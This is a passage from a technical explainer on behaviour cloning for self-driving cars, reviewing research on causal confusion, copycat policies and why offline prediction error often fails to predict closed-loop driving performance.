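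Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, used these ideas to prove guarantees for two practices that were already common in robotics. One is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and the robot carries out several of them before the policy receives a new state measurement. This prevents errors from growing exponentially if the robot is open-loop stable and the chunks are long enough.

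In an invented example, a machine left alone keeps 90% of its error at each step. A faulty policy adds back 15% of the current error, so the error grows by 5% per step and is 63% larger after ten steps. If the policy instead observes the machine once and predicts all ten actions, the error it adds starts at 15% of the original error and halves with each action, because the policy predicts that the machine will settle. After ten steps, 48% of the original error is left. The policy is no more accurate, but it responds to the results of its own errors less often.

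Steering without feedback is unsafe because a car with a heading error keeps moving sideways until the steering corrects it. Zhang and colleagues note that a robot becomes more stable when the policy outputs desired positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them. A car whose controller follows a planned path gets some of this benefit within each plan. But if each new plan starts from the car's current position, an offset from the lane centre can persist from one plan to the next. Longer action chunks also delay the response to a pedestrian.

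For machines that are not open-loop stable, Zhang and colleagues recommend collecting exploratory data by adding random noise to some of the expert's actions, as DART does. The noise needn't push the car into every possible state, because a policy can push the car off course only through its actions, and noise in the actions pushes the car in the same directions. The size of the noise can also stay fixed.

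They conclude that, in theory, it is unnecessary to repeatedly ask an expert about the policy's own mistakes. In tests with a simulated running animal, strong enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data over several rounds. With a simulated humanoid, these methods could do worse, partly because the early policies moved badly. The guarantee still relies on an expert who can recover from the noise.

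All of these are worst-case theorems. The limits on harm hold for every system that meets their conditions, so an ordinary system may do far better. The negative results show only that some bad system exists. If a car's position error grew by 5% per step at 30 steps a second, the error would go from a millimetre to a metre in under five seconds. The errors of NVIDIA's test car evidently did not grow like this, since it could drive for miles without an intervention. The shifted camera views in its training data had also spread out the data in roughly the way the positive theorems show to be helpful.

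### A regression model of the machine

Engineers can also use regression to model the machine instead of the driver. They record how a car or motor responds to commands, fit a model to the recordings, and use it to design a controller. A low validation error can mislead them in the same way.

Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, compare two machines that control engineers would write as

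100/(s + 1) and 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²)

This notation is shorthand for equations about rates of change. The simple machine on the left has an input u and an output y that follow y′ = −y + 100u. The lagging machine on the right is the same, except that its input first passes through two smoothing stages, each with a lag of 0.025 seconds. When the input switches from 0 to 1, both outputs climb smoothly towards 100 over a few seconds. They never differ by more than about 4.5, and their root-mean-square difference over the first five seconds is about 1.6. Used as a regression model of the lagging machine, the simple one would explain more than 99% of the variance in this test.

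A controller now sets each machine's input to the target minus the output, u = r − y, which Åström and Murray call unit feedback. The simple machine becomes y′ = −101y + 100r, so its output settles at 99% of the target within about 0.05 seconds. The lagging machine needs about that long to pass a correction on, so its output is already past the target while the earlier correction is still arriving. The controller then corrects in the other direction, again too late, like someone adjusting a shower tap when the water takes time to change temperature. The output swings about seven times a second, and the swings double in size roughly every half-second.

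Whether the missing lag matters depends on how strongly the controller reacts. If it corrected only 80% of the difference, both machines would be stable. A test in which the input changes once and then stays constant is of little help in judging this, because the machines differ in how they respond to rapid changes, and feedback produces those changes.

Conversely, a model with a large prediction error can closely match a system once both are under feedback. The machine 100/(s − 1) follows y′ = y + 100u, so its output grows without limit when the input is constant, and the simple machine predicts that output very badly. Under unit feedback, however, the growing machine follows y′ = −99y + 100r and behaves almost exactly like the simple one.

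Åström and Murray therefore recommend comparing models with the Vinnicombe metric, which measures how differently two machines behave under feedback on a scale from 0 to 1. The simple and lagging machines are 0.98 apart, and the simple and growing machines are 0.02 apart. For reasonable robustness, this distance should be below a third. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a software tutorial that reuses the example, adds that the right measure of similarity may depend on the models' purpose.

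A car's steering motor also responds with a lag, and a model fitted to slow manoeuvres could miss it. A lag of 0.05 seconds would hardly matter for the expert in the lane-keeping example, who takes seconds to correct an offset. But the same lag could make a controller oscillate if it tried to remove every error within a tenth of a second.

Åström and Murray's cruise controller tolerates large errors in the model of the car. They designed it for a car of 1,600 kilograms in fourth gear at 25 metres per second, then varied the mass up to 2,000 kilograms, the gear from third to fifth and the speed from 10 to 40 metres per second. When the simulated car met a 3° hill, its largest speed error stayed between 0.2 and 0.6 metres per second. They also calculated that, at the frequency where the loop is most sensitive to model error, it would tolerate an error as large as 87% of the car's response,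 as long as the unmodelled part was itself stable.

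## Models that predict the driver by copying past motion

Feedback also changes what a model's inputs mean. In recorded driving, a car's speed and steering over the last second are good evidence of what the driver will do next, because the driver chose them for reasons that usually still hold. Once the model is driving, they result from its own outputs and are evidence only of what it has already done. A model that relies on them can predict recorded driving very well and still fail to respond to the road.

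### The car that never moves off

Drivers change their actions slowly compared with a camera's frame rate, so neighbouring frames have nearly the same label. Suppose the steering angles in successive frames have a correlation of 0.99. A program that repeats the last recorded angle then has an MSE of 2 × (1 − 0.99) = 2% of the variance of the steering, so it explains 98% of the variance without using the camera images. In closed loop, it would hold its starting angle, so a car that started on a bend would keep driving in a circle.

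Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds. At ten frames a second, that is 300 frames labeled "stay". The light turns green, and in the next frame the driver moves off. A model that repeats the previous action makes one error in about 300 frames, at the frame where the driver starts. It is right again from the following frame on, because the recording now contains "go" as the previous action.

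In closed loop, the previous action is the model's own. That action was "stay", so the model outputs "stay" again, and the car never starts. If the car had been moving when the model took over, it would not have stopped for the light.

A model that responds to the light instead of past motion, but half a second later than the driver, still drives off normally. It is wrong on about five frames, five times as many as the copying model. Recording at 30 frames a second would widen the gap, because the slower model would be wrong on 15 of the 900 frames and the copying model still on only one.

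A network can learn to copy the driver's previous action without being designed to. Training favours any input that lowers the loss, and the previous action can be inferred from a speed reading of zero or from two successive images with no movement between them. Held-out recordings don't reveal the copying, because the same person was driving in them and the cue predicts that person's actions there too.

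### More information, worse control

The usual name for this problem, causal confusion, comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). It occurs when a policy fails because it has mistaken something that accompanies the expert's action for the cause of that action. The paper's example is a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the driver's recorded actions well, but on the road the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard is hidden, the network has to learn to brake for the pedestrian instead.

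They tested the idea on five simulated tasks, including the video game Pong and MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. One set of policies received the usual inputs, and the other also received the expert's previous action, which in the video games was a small number drawn on the screen. Both sets reached almost zero validation error, but the policies with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well or never performed as well. In Pong, they scored lower in the game even though their validation loss was lower.

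Statistics from the recordings could not identify the misleading input. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's next action, while the two real causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits. Switching the brake light on by hand would show that it does not make the driver brake, but ordinary recordings contain no such interventions.

The paper's closest evidence on driving comes from an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They trained the same network with and without the car's past positions. Adding the past positions lowered the validation error from 0.989 to 0.834, but the car covered about half the distance, needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, so the size of that difference is uncertain. Performance worsened even though the training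 data already included disturbances of the expert, much like the recovery data described earlier.

### Cars that stay stopped

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a common failure in the CARLA simulator, called the inertia problem, in which the car stops and fails to start again. The network received a camera image, a navigation command and the car's speed. In the training data, a stationary car almost always stayed still in the next frame, so the network learned to associate low speed with no throttle.

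The team tested two versions of the network without other traffic, in a town and weather that neither had trained on. The version trained on more data did worse.

| Training data | Reached the goal | Ran out of time or never restarted | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 91% | 4% | 5% |
| 100 hours | 55% | 42% | 3% |

Greater caution at traffic lights probably doesn't explain the second network's timeouts. It crossed lights on red more often than the first network, 78% of the time compared with 64%, and only 2% of its runs in the familiar town ended in a timeout. Retraining the same network can change such results considerably, but the average share of stalled runs across four training runs also rose with more data. Codevilla and colleagues suggest that the variety in a driving dataset grows more slowly than its most common behaviour, so extra hours mostly strengthen the habit of copying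 past motion.

The remedy was to make the network also predict the car's speed from the image. This encourages it to use visual cues for how fast to drive, such as free space or a green light. In the unfamiliar town, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% without traffic but only from 54% to 56% with regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

### Low displacement error without cameras

Researchers have often compared path planners by displacement error on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 short recorded drives, mainly from Boston and Singapore. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a network that used no images. Its input was 21 numbers giving the car's positions and headings in four past frames, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. The network had two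 hidden layers and about 283,000 weights.

The small network's average error over the next three seconds was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, the best camera-based planner in the comparison. With only past positions as input, the network's error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49, then adding velocity to 0.35, and adding the command to 0.29. The command was computed from the recorded future, as was common practice. For example, it was "turn left" if the car moved more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds. VAD had a lower collision rate, 0.14% compared with 0.19%, but the difference is two or three of 4,819 samples. Zhai and colleagues call their network an "impractical toy" that could not drive a real car.

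In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) objected that the past positions might leak the answer, and removed them. Their version, Ego-MLP, received only the car's current motion and the command. They also retrained VAD and UniAD without information about the car's own motion, and counted how often the predicted paths ran into the edge of the road.

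| Planner | Uses cameras | Receives its own motion | Displacement error | Hits the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP | no | yes | 0.35 m | 2.9% |
| VAD | yes | yes | 0.37 m | 2.5% |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 m | 1.6% |
| Straight on at current speed | no | yes | 0.83 m | 8.6% |
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 m | 1.9% |
| VAD | yes | no | 1.25 m | 3.8% |

Without data on the car's own motion, UniAD had almost three times the displacement error of Ego-MLP, but its planned paths hit the road edge a third less often than Ego-MLP's. Always driving straight ahead gave a lower displacement error than either camera planner without motion data.

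Displacement error on nuScenes depends heavily on knowing the car's speed and very little on seeing the road. If a planner estimates speed from images and is off by 0.5 metres per second, its predicted position will be off by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres after one, two and three seconds, even if it has detected every pedestrian. A network given the exact speed avoids that error. The car is driving more or less straight in 73.9% of the data, so continuing its present motion is usually close to what the driver did.

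Li and colleagues also tested whether VAD used its cameras. With blank images, its object detection failed completely, but its displacement error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. With normal images but a halved speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres. The blank-image test is more revealing, because a false speed reading would increase any planner's error.

Relying on displacement error could also lead developers to discard map recognition, even though it can be useful. When the team trained its own simple planner to recognise the road map as well, the planner's displacement error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, but the share of its paths that hit the road edge fell from 4.3% to 2.6%.

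The choice of recordings matters as much as the metric. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested Zhai's network on a benchmark with a wider range of driving behaviour. The network had the highest displacement error of the planners compared and also drove worst in closed loop, with a success rate of 1%. Recordings with enough turns, stops and starts can expose a model that only continues the car's present motion.

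### The cost of hiding the cue

Withholding speed and history makes it harder for a model to copy past motion, but it also removes useful information. A single image does not show how fast the car is going or whether the gap to the car in front is shrinking. Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input because a network without it can't learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed.

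Using past frames can also cause problems other than copying. In *Driving Speed as a Hidden Factor Behind Distribution Shift*, Roosild (2022) trained networks to steer a toy car from either one camera frame or three. The three-frame network performed worse at an unfamiliar speed because the differences between successive frames were unlike any in the training data. Developers often test real cars at reduced speed for safety, so they could mistake this effect for causal confusion.

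A compromise is to hide the cue in a random share of the training examples, so that the network also learns to act without it. ChauffeurNet did this with the car's past motion. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two later planners that use similar methods: PlanTF masks the car's own motion, and PLUTO removes the vehicle in front from some examples. De Haan and colleagues found that random masking helped in MountainCar and with a simulated hopping robot, but in only one of three video games.

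For their own method, they trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs, let it drive with different subsets, and kept the subset that scored best. Thirty inputs have about a billion subsets, so they assumed that each input adds to the score separately. With that assumption, tens of runs were enough in the two simpler tasks. The method worked less well when each input number mixed several facts, as camera pixels do. Like DAgger, it requires letting an untested policy drive.

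In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) choose the states from which demonstrations start instead of questioning the expert. Under certain assumptions, their method never masks an input that influences the expert. They tested it on balancing a pole and moving a simple robot arm. The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) needs only recordings, but it must assume that the previous action is the misleading cue.

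Developers can also give more weight to the moments when the driver changes action. At the traffic light, the single frame where the driver starts could count 300 times, as much as all the waiting frames combined, so missing the start by copying past motion would add much more to the loss. But a network that can't detect the light clearly would then lower its loss by predicting "go" whenever the chance of a start exceeded 1 in 301. The car could creep into the junction on red, which is worse than staying put. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) adds that correcting the bias in a dataset does not change how information flows inside the network. It proposes processing the scene and the car's own motion separately before combining them, though this can make it harder to train the network on several tasks at once.

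Training in closed loop may let a policy keep information about the car's motion without misusing it. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tests planners trained with and without the car's velocity, acceleration, steering angle and rate of turn. It also compares behaviour cloning with a method that lets the policy drive among recorded traffic and rewards it for staying close to the expert's position and speed. The scores are out of 100 and come from nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark built on real driving logs.

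| Network and training | Without its own motion | With its own motion |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, behaviour cloning | 61.3 | 54.8 |
| Small network, behaviour cloning | 54.9 | 53.6 |
| Same small network, closed-loop training | 78.8 | 90.4 |

The same four readings that hurt the cloned policies helped the one trained in closed loop, probably because repeating its own past motion doesn't help a policy when that motion may have been wrong. Canevaro and colleagues consider the result consistent with causal confusion but not proof of it, and the readings only slightly worsened the small cloned network's performance. Closed-loop training took 100 million simulated steps, or about 30 hours on a machine with four graphics cards.

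### Evidence from current planners

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) still lists copying the expert's previous action and relying on the car's own motion among the known faults of learned planners. Canevaro and colleagues point out that the closed-loop score of Diffusion Planner, a recent model trained on recordings, drops by nearly ten points when the model also receives the car's own motion.

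Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, tested how well DrivoR, a current planner, performs without cameras, using only the car's motion and a navigation command. Its NAVSIM score fell from 93.7 to 72.9, still far above the 20.7 for driving at constant velocity. On Bench2Drive, where the planner drives whole routes in CARLA and every route starts from a standstill, its success rate fell from 30.5% to 2.4%.

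They then gave the planner stored camera data from earlier drives at the same places, which showed the road but not the current traffic. Its NAVSIM score rose to 91.1. It even stopped at some red lights it could not see. In most of those scenes, the recorded speed and acceleration showed that the human driver had already begun to brake, and the planner only had to keep braking.

That help disappears when the planner's own motion replaces the recorded motion. In 14 scenes from the RealEngine simulator, the version with stored data scored 87.1 for plans made from recorded states but 72.3 when it drove in closed loop. DrivoR with cameras scored 86.6 from recorded states and 88.2 in closed loop. These experiments show that a planner can earn a high offline score by continuing the human driver's motion, but not that DrivoR does so when its cameras are working.

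Guo and colleagues tested whether the planner SparseDrive relied on the wrong objects by removing detected objects one at a time and measuring how far its plan moved. Objects that could affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence on average as those that could not. But in some frames, an irrelevant object moved the plan as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the displacement error by less than 0.1 metres, so it would be hard to tell from the error which objects the planner had relied on.

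Some planners still stop and stay stopped. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released planners on turns at junctions. On the turns from the HUGSIM simulator, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 stalled in 30% of cases and another planner, garage, in 17%, while the other four almost never did. The study did not trace the stalls to copying past motion, and a planner can also stop because it misjudges an obstacle or the route.

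## Experiments that compared prediction error with driving

Averaging, drift and copying explain how a model can predict well and drive badly. To find out how often this happens among the models a developer might choose between, researchers score the same models on recordings and in closed loop and compare the results.

### Forty-five networks in a simulated town

Codevilla and colleagues published the founding study in 2018. They trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator from a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. The networks differed in the amount of training data (0.2 to 80 hours), the cameras that supplied it, the number of layers, the loss function and other settings. The networks controlled only the steering, while the expert program controlled the throttle and brake.

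In each driving test, a network attempted 25 trips among moving cars and pedestrians, and the team recorded the share it completed. They ran the offline and driving tests at 11 stages of each network's training. Some tests took place in the town where the training data came from. The correlations below come from the harder tests, in a second town and in weather that no network had trained on.

The correlation between steering MSE and success rate had a magnitude of 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect linear relation). Squaring it gives the share of the variation in success rate that a straight-line fit to MSE accounts for, which is about 15%.

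This figure covers only the lower-error half of the results. Leaving out the worst networks probably lowers the correlation, because a network that has learned almost nothing has a high error and also crashes, but developers don't need help rejecting such networks.

Two networks had the same MSE in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 1 of 25 trips (4%) and the other completed 14 (56%). That gap is far too large to be chance. The better network had trained on balanced data, with equal numbers of examples from eight ranges of steering angle. Smaller gaps in the study are weak evidence of a real difference, because a single trip changes the completion rate by 4 percentage points.

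The team also examined two networks with similar prediction errors. The first was trained with squared error and a front camera, the second with absolute error and three cameras. On the recordings, both often deviated from the expert, and neither looked obviously worse. In closed loop, the first network could follow a straight road for a while but crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The second completed most of its trials. The clearest sign of this difference in the recordings was one large, brief error that the first network made in a turn, which hardly affects an average over hours of driving.

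Changing the validation recordings raised the correlation more than anything else did. It rose from 0.39 to 0.54 when the recordings included random steering disturbances and the expert's corrections. With images from two side cameras, facing 30° to the left and right, it rose to 0.77, so MSE accounted for about 59% of the variation in success. Both changes add views that the expert's normal driving rarely produces, as recovery data do in training, so they can expose faults like the wrong sign in the lane-keeping example.

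### Other ways to score the same predictions

Many existing datasets have only a front camera and undisturbed driving, so Codevilla and colleagues also looked for better metrics on recordings of that kind. Write aᵢ for the recorded steering angle in frame i, âᵢ for the predicted one and vᵢ for the car's speed. Besides squared and absolute error, they tested four metrics:

- Speed-weighted absolute error is the average of |aᵢ − âᵢ|vᵢ, because a steering error moves a fast car further off course.
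- Cumulative speed-weighted error adds up (a − â)v over several successive frames before taking the absolute value, so errors to the left and right cancel out.
- Quantized classification error sorts each angle into "left", "straight" or "right", using a threshold σ on either side of zero, and counts the share of frames where the predicted category is wrong.
- Thresholded relative error counts the share of frames where the error is at least a fraction α of the recorded angle. The team's detailed comparison used α = 0.1.

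The three invented models on the gentle bend show how these metrics differ. Model A's errors alternated between right and left, model B made one large error, and model C always steered 1° too far to the right. The table omits the car's speed because it is constant here. The last column shows how strongly each metric correlated with success in the study.

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Model C | Correlation with success |
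|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Mean absolute error | 1° | 0.5° | 1° | 0.61 |
| Cumulative error over four frames | 0° | 2° | 4° | no improvement on absolute error |
| Quantized error, σ = 1.5° | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0.65 |
| Thresholded relative error, α = 0.1 | 100% | 25% | 100% | 0.64 |

Codevilla and colleagues were surprised that neither accumulating errors nor weighting them by speed improved the correlation with driving. The cumulative metric might be expected to predict driving best, because it is the only one that puts the drifting model C alone in last place. One possible reason it didn't help is that feedback corrects much of a steady drift. The network that crashed in every trial failed in turns, and missing a turn is a wrong decision, not a buildup of small errors.

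Quantized error had the highest correlation in the study, yet model C gets a perfect score on it with this threshold. A metric can therefore work well across many networks and still miss a dangerous fault in one of them. The differences between 0.61, 0.64 and 0.65 are too small to matter much, especially because the team picked the better half of the networks separately for each metric.

They then imitated a developer's usual task, choosing the best value of one setting while the others stay fixed. Six settings and two towns gave 12 choices. The network with the lowest MSE drove best in 6 of them, and the network with the lowest thresholded relative error drove best in 10. Counting ties, a random choice would have been right in nearly 5, so MSE was hardly better than guessing. The 12 choices are not independent, because some networks appear in several of them.

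Thresholded relative error is still hard to interpret as a measure of quality. In the new town, even the network that scored best on it was off by 10% or more in 92% of frames. On a straight road the recorded steering angle is close to zero, so almost any error exceeds 10% of it.

Absolute numbers can also be misleading on real recordings. Codevilla and colleagues tested three published models on 1,816 dashboard videos from the Berkeley DeepDrive collection. The models choose among accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right, so their score is the share of correct choices.

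| Model | All frames | Straight | Stopping | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | 78.0% | 90.0% | 72.0% | 32.4% |
| With memory of earlier images | 81.8% | 90.2% | 78.1% | 49.3% |
| With memory and a different image network | 83.3% | 90.4% | 80.7% | 50.7% |

The first model averaged 78% but was wrong in two-thirds of turns. The models are almost equal on straight roads and differ by up to 18 percentage points in turns, but their averages differ by only 5 points. The test shows how an average can hide weak performance in turns, but it doesn't show which model is safest because no car drove in it.

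### Giving more weight to uncertain frames

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with models that also controlled the car's speed. Their 82 models were variants of TransFuser, the waypoint planner that slowed down at green lights. The variants differed in image network, training time and whether they received laser range data. The team also tested versions with 10% to 30% of the network randomly switched off, to get a wider range of driving ability. The 36 test routes in CARLA averaged 1.5 kilometres. The main measure of driving was the driving score rather than the success rate.

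The two metrics that had done best in 2018 did worse here. Thresholded relative error had a correlation of 0.56 with the driving score, and quantized error only 0.22. Both measure only steering, but these cars could also fail by not braking. The threshold for quantized error was half the steering range, so most frames presumably counted as "straight" whatever the model predicted. The distance between the predicted and recorded end points, an ordinary displacement error, correlated more strongly with the driving score than either.

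Aich and colleagues suspected that models fail mainly in rare or difficult situations, where they are also uncertain. Their uncertainty-weighted error gives those frames more influence:

1. Run the model several times on the same frame, each time with different random parts of the network switched off.
2. Calculate the variance uᵢ of the predictions, which is high when they disagree.
3. Raise the variance to a power γ, which controls how much more the uncertain frames count.
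4. Multiply the model's error in that frame by uᵢ^γ, and average the result over all frames.
5. Do this for more than one kind of error, such as absolute and squared error, and add the averages with suitable weights.

Suppose a recording has 99 easy frames with a variance of 0.01 and one difficult frame with a variance of 1. Model P has an error of 0.02 in the easy frames and 0.5 in the difficult one. Model Q has errors of 0.03 and 0.1. P has the lower average error, 0.025 compared with 0.031. With γ = 1, however, Q has the lower weighted error, 0.0013 compared with 0.0052.

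The new metric's correlation with the driving score was 0.69, 0.08 higher than the best earlier metric's. It rose to 0.80 when the team measured disagreement between separately trained networks instead of switching off parts of one. The power γ and the weights in the last step are adjustable, so the correlation would be somewhat inflated if the team had tuned them on the same 82 models.

Another test used the variances from a single model to weight every model's errors. The correlation was 0.67 when the variances came from a model early in training and 0.73 when they came from one later in training. The metric can therefore work without calculating variances separately for each model. Most of the benefit seems to come from finding the difficult frames in the recordings.

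The weighting would not help at a well-recorded traffic island, where networks trained on squared error agree on the average that leads into it.

Results on small real vehicles were mixed. Indoors, with steady light, a level floor, traffic lights and mechanical toys crossing the vehicle's path, uncertainty-weighted error had the highest correlation with all five measures of driving. The outdoor test used a converted radio-controlled car on uneven ground, with five turns and three pedestrians crossing. The weighted error predicted success best, but the plain absolute error of steering and throttle predicted the driving score better. Both tests are weak evidence about how a full-sized car would drive in traffic.

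### Planners that rank in the opposite order

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) used the nuPlan benchmark to compare learned planners with planners that follow hand-written rules. Planners with better offline scores tended to have worse closed-loop scores. The offline score measures how closely a planner predicts the human driver's position and heading over eight seconds. The closed-loop score covers collisions, staying on the road, progress, speed limits and comfort in 15-second simulations. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. In the closed-loop results below, other vehicles react to the planner's car.

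| Planner | Type | Offline score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | rules | 38 | 77 |

The correlation between the two columns is about −0.9, so choosing by offline score would have selected one of the worst drivers. IDM follows the middle of a lane and uses a formula published in 2000 to adjust its speed to the car in front. PDM-Closed creates 15 variations of an IDM-style plan, simulates each for four seconds and follows the best. PDM-Open is a small network that receives only the centerline of the route and the car's recent motion.

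Dauner and colleagues illustrate the reversal with one scene. IDM took a different lane from the human driver, so its predicted path was far from the recorded one, but it stayed on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but in closed loop its small errors carried over into its next predictions, and it eventually left the road.

Dauner and colleagues also built a hybrid planner, in which a network adjusts PDM-Closed's plans to look more like human driving. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, so they let the network adjust only the later part. The offline score doubled from 42 to 84, while the closed-loop score stayed at 92 because the car drove exactly as before. When they let the network adjust the first two seconds as well, the offline score rose slightly to 87 and the closed-loop score fell to 58. An eight-second displacement score therefore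 depends mostly on predictions that the controller never uses. To measure how human-like a planner is, they recommend scoring only the first two seconds of its plans.

The closed-loop scores also have weaknesses. PDM-Closed chooses its plans with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's, and the other vehicles in this test use IDM. The human driver's recorded path scores only 80, less than PDM-Closed, but this doesn't show that PDM-Closed is safer than a person. It can't change lanes, and like every planner in the test it receives an exact map and the true position of every object. The reversal on nuPlan is therefore good evidence that displacement error is a poor measure of driving, but weak evidence that rule-based planners would drive well on real roads.

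In other comparisons, prediction error and driving performance disagreed, but not in a complete reversal. In *DriveE2E*, VAD had the lowest displacement error of five planners, but UniAD drove best, with a success rate of 47%. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) combined planners with models that predict other road users' movements. More accurate predictions did not always lead to better driving, and some models with up to 86% fewer parameters worked as well or better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found no significant correlation between displacement error and driving score across seven recent planners, although with so few planners, only a very strong correlation would have been significant.

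*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) compares three openpilot policies, two of which later drove real cars. One policy trained only on recordings. The other two trained in closed loop, one on recorded images altered to match the car's new position and the other on video from a generative model. The simulator tests measured whether each policy could return to the middle of a lane and change lanes.

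| Training | Offline path error | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane changes passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 0.361 | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
| Closed loop, altered images | 0.369 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
| Closed loop, generated video | 0.394 | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

Of the three policies, the one with the lowest offline error was the only one that could not reliably stay in its lane. The other two provided driver assistance to 500 openpilot users for about two months.

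### Larger models that improved on both counts

The most important evidence that lower prediction error accompanies better driving comes from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 versions of one model, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on recordings from 447,000 hours of human driving. As they increased training compute, model size and the amount of data, the offline loss fell steadily, and displacement errors and the number of closed-loop failures also fell.

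These models assign probabilities to a fixed set of small movements, much as a classification network does with steering bins, so they are not regression models. Their input is a description of the road, the traffic lights and other road users' movements instead of camera images. The team first trained the models to predict the movements of eight road users at once, then briefly retrained them to plan for Waymo's car along a given route.

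Each closed-loop test lasted 30 simulated seconds, with some vehicles replaying recorded motion and others reacting to the car. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible plans. The software picked the plan closest on average to the others, with a bonus for progress, and the car followed it until the next pick. The team adjusted the bonus for each model so that all drove about equally assertively. Otherwise, differences in assertiveness might have been mistaken for effects of model size.

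Baniodeh and colleagues counted a scenario as a failure if the car collided, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The failure count therefore partly measures imitation, and a lower count doesn't by itself prove that collisions became rarer. They also caution that they tested too narrow a range of computing power to establish a precise law for closed-loop failures. They still conclude that offline performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

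Waymo's researchers attribute the conflict with earlier studies to the choice of models. Most of those studies compared planners that differed in design, size and training objective, any of which could affect prediction and driving differently. Waymo changed only the scale and kept the design and training objective the same.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) partly supports this. Behaviour-cloned models with the same design drove better in a simulator as their training data grew, but the improvement levelled off at about 20,000 scenes.

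But the two scores don't always improve together, even when the design stays the same. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a simple regression model at NVIDIA on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. The model predicts a single path from camera images, the car's current motion and a navigation command. Its displacement error was still falling at 8,192 hours. In closed loop, the distance it drove before leaving the road stopped improving after 256 hours, about 3% of the data, at about one kilometre. At 100 km/h, that is one failure every 36 seconds.

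This test covered only two motorway scenarios with little traffic, and the model may have performed worse because it was trained on real images and tested on simulated ones. Altering the training images to reduce this difference did not help, and neither did a larger planning network. Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to the unfamiliar situations that the model's own errors lead to, and suggest training it on examples of recovery from them.

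In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch between prediction error and driving performance, using up to four million recorded examples. Displacement error fell predictably as the data grew. In closed loop, the scores for navigation and efficiency kept rising, but gains in safety and comfort slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. The offline test had 1,300 cases and the closed-loop test had 100 others, so differences between the two sets of cases may explain some of the disagreement.

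Waymo's models differ from NVIDIA's in input, output, amount of data and definition of failure. No experiment has yet shown which of these differences explains why one family kept improving in closed loop and the other did not.

### How both results can hold

Lower error can go with better driving inside each of two families of models and with worse driving when someone compares the families. Here are six invented models, three of each design:

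| Model | Displacement error | Failures in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Design X, small | 0.5 m | 30 |
| Design X, medium | 0.4 m | 20 |
| Design X, large | 0.3 m | 10 |
| Design Y, small | 0.8 m | 12 |
| Design Y, medium | 0.7 m | 8 |
| Design Y, large | 0.6 m | 4 |

Within each design, displacement error and the number of failures have a correlation of 1, but across all six models the correlation is −0.29. A team working only on design X would be right to check its progress with displacement error. But if it used displacement error to choose between the designs, it would pick a model that fails 10 times in 100 runs over one that fails 4 times.

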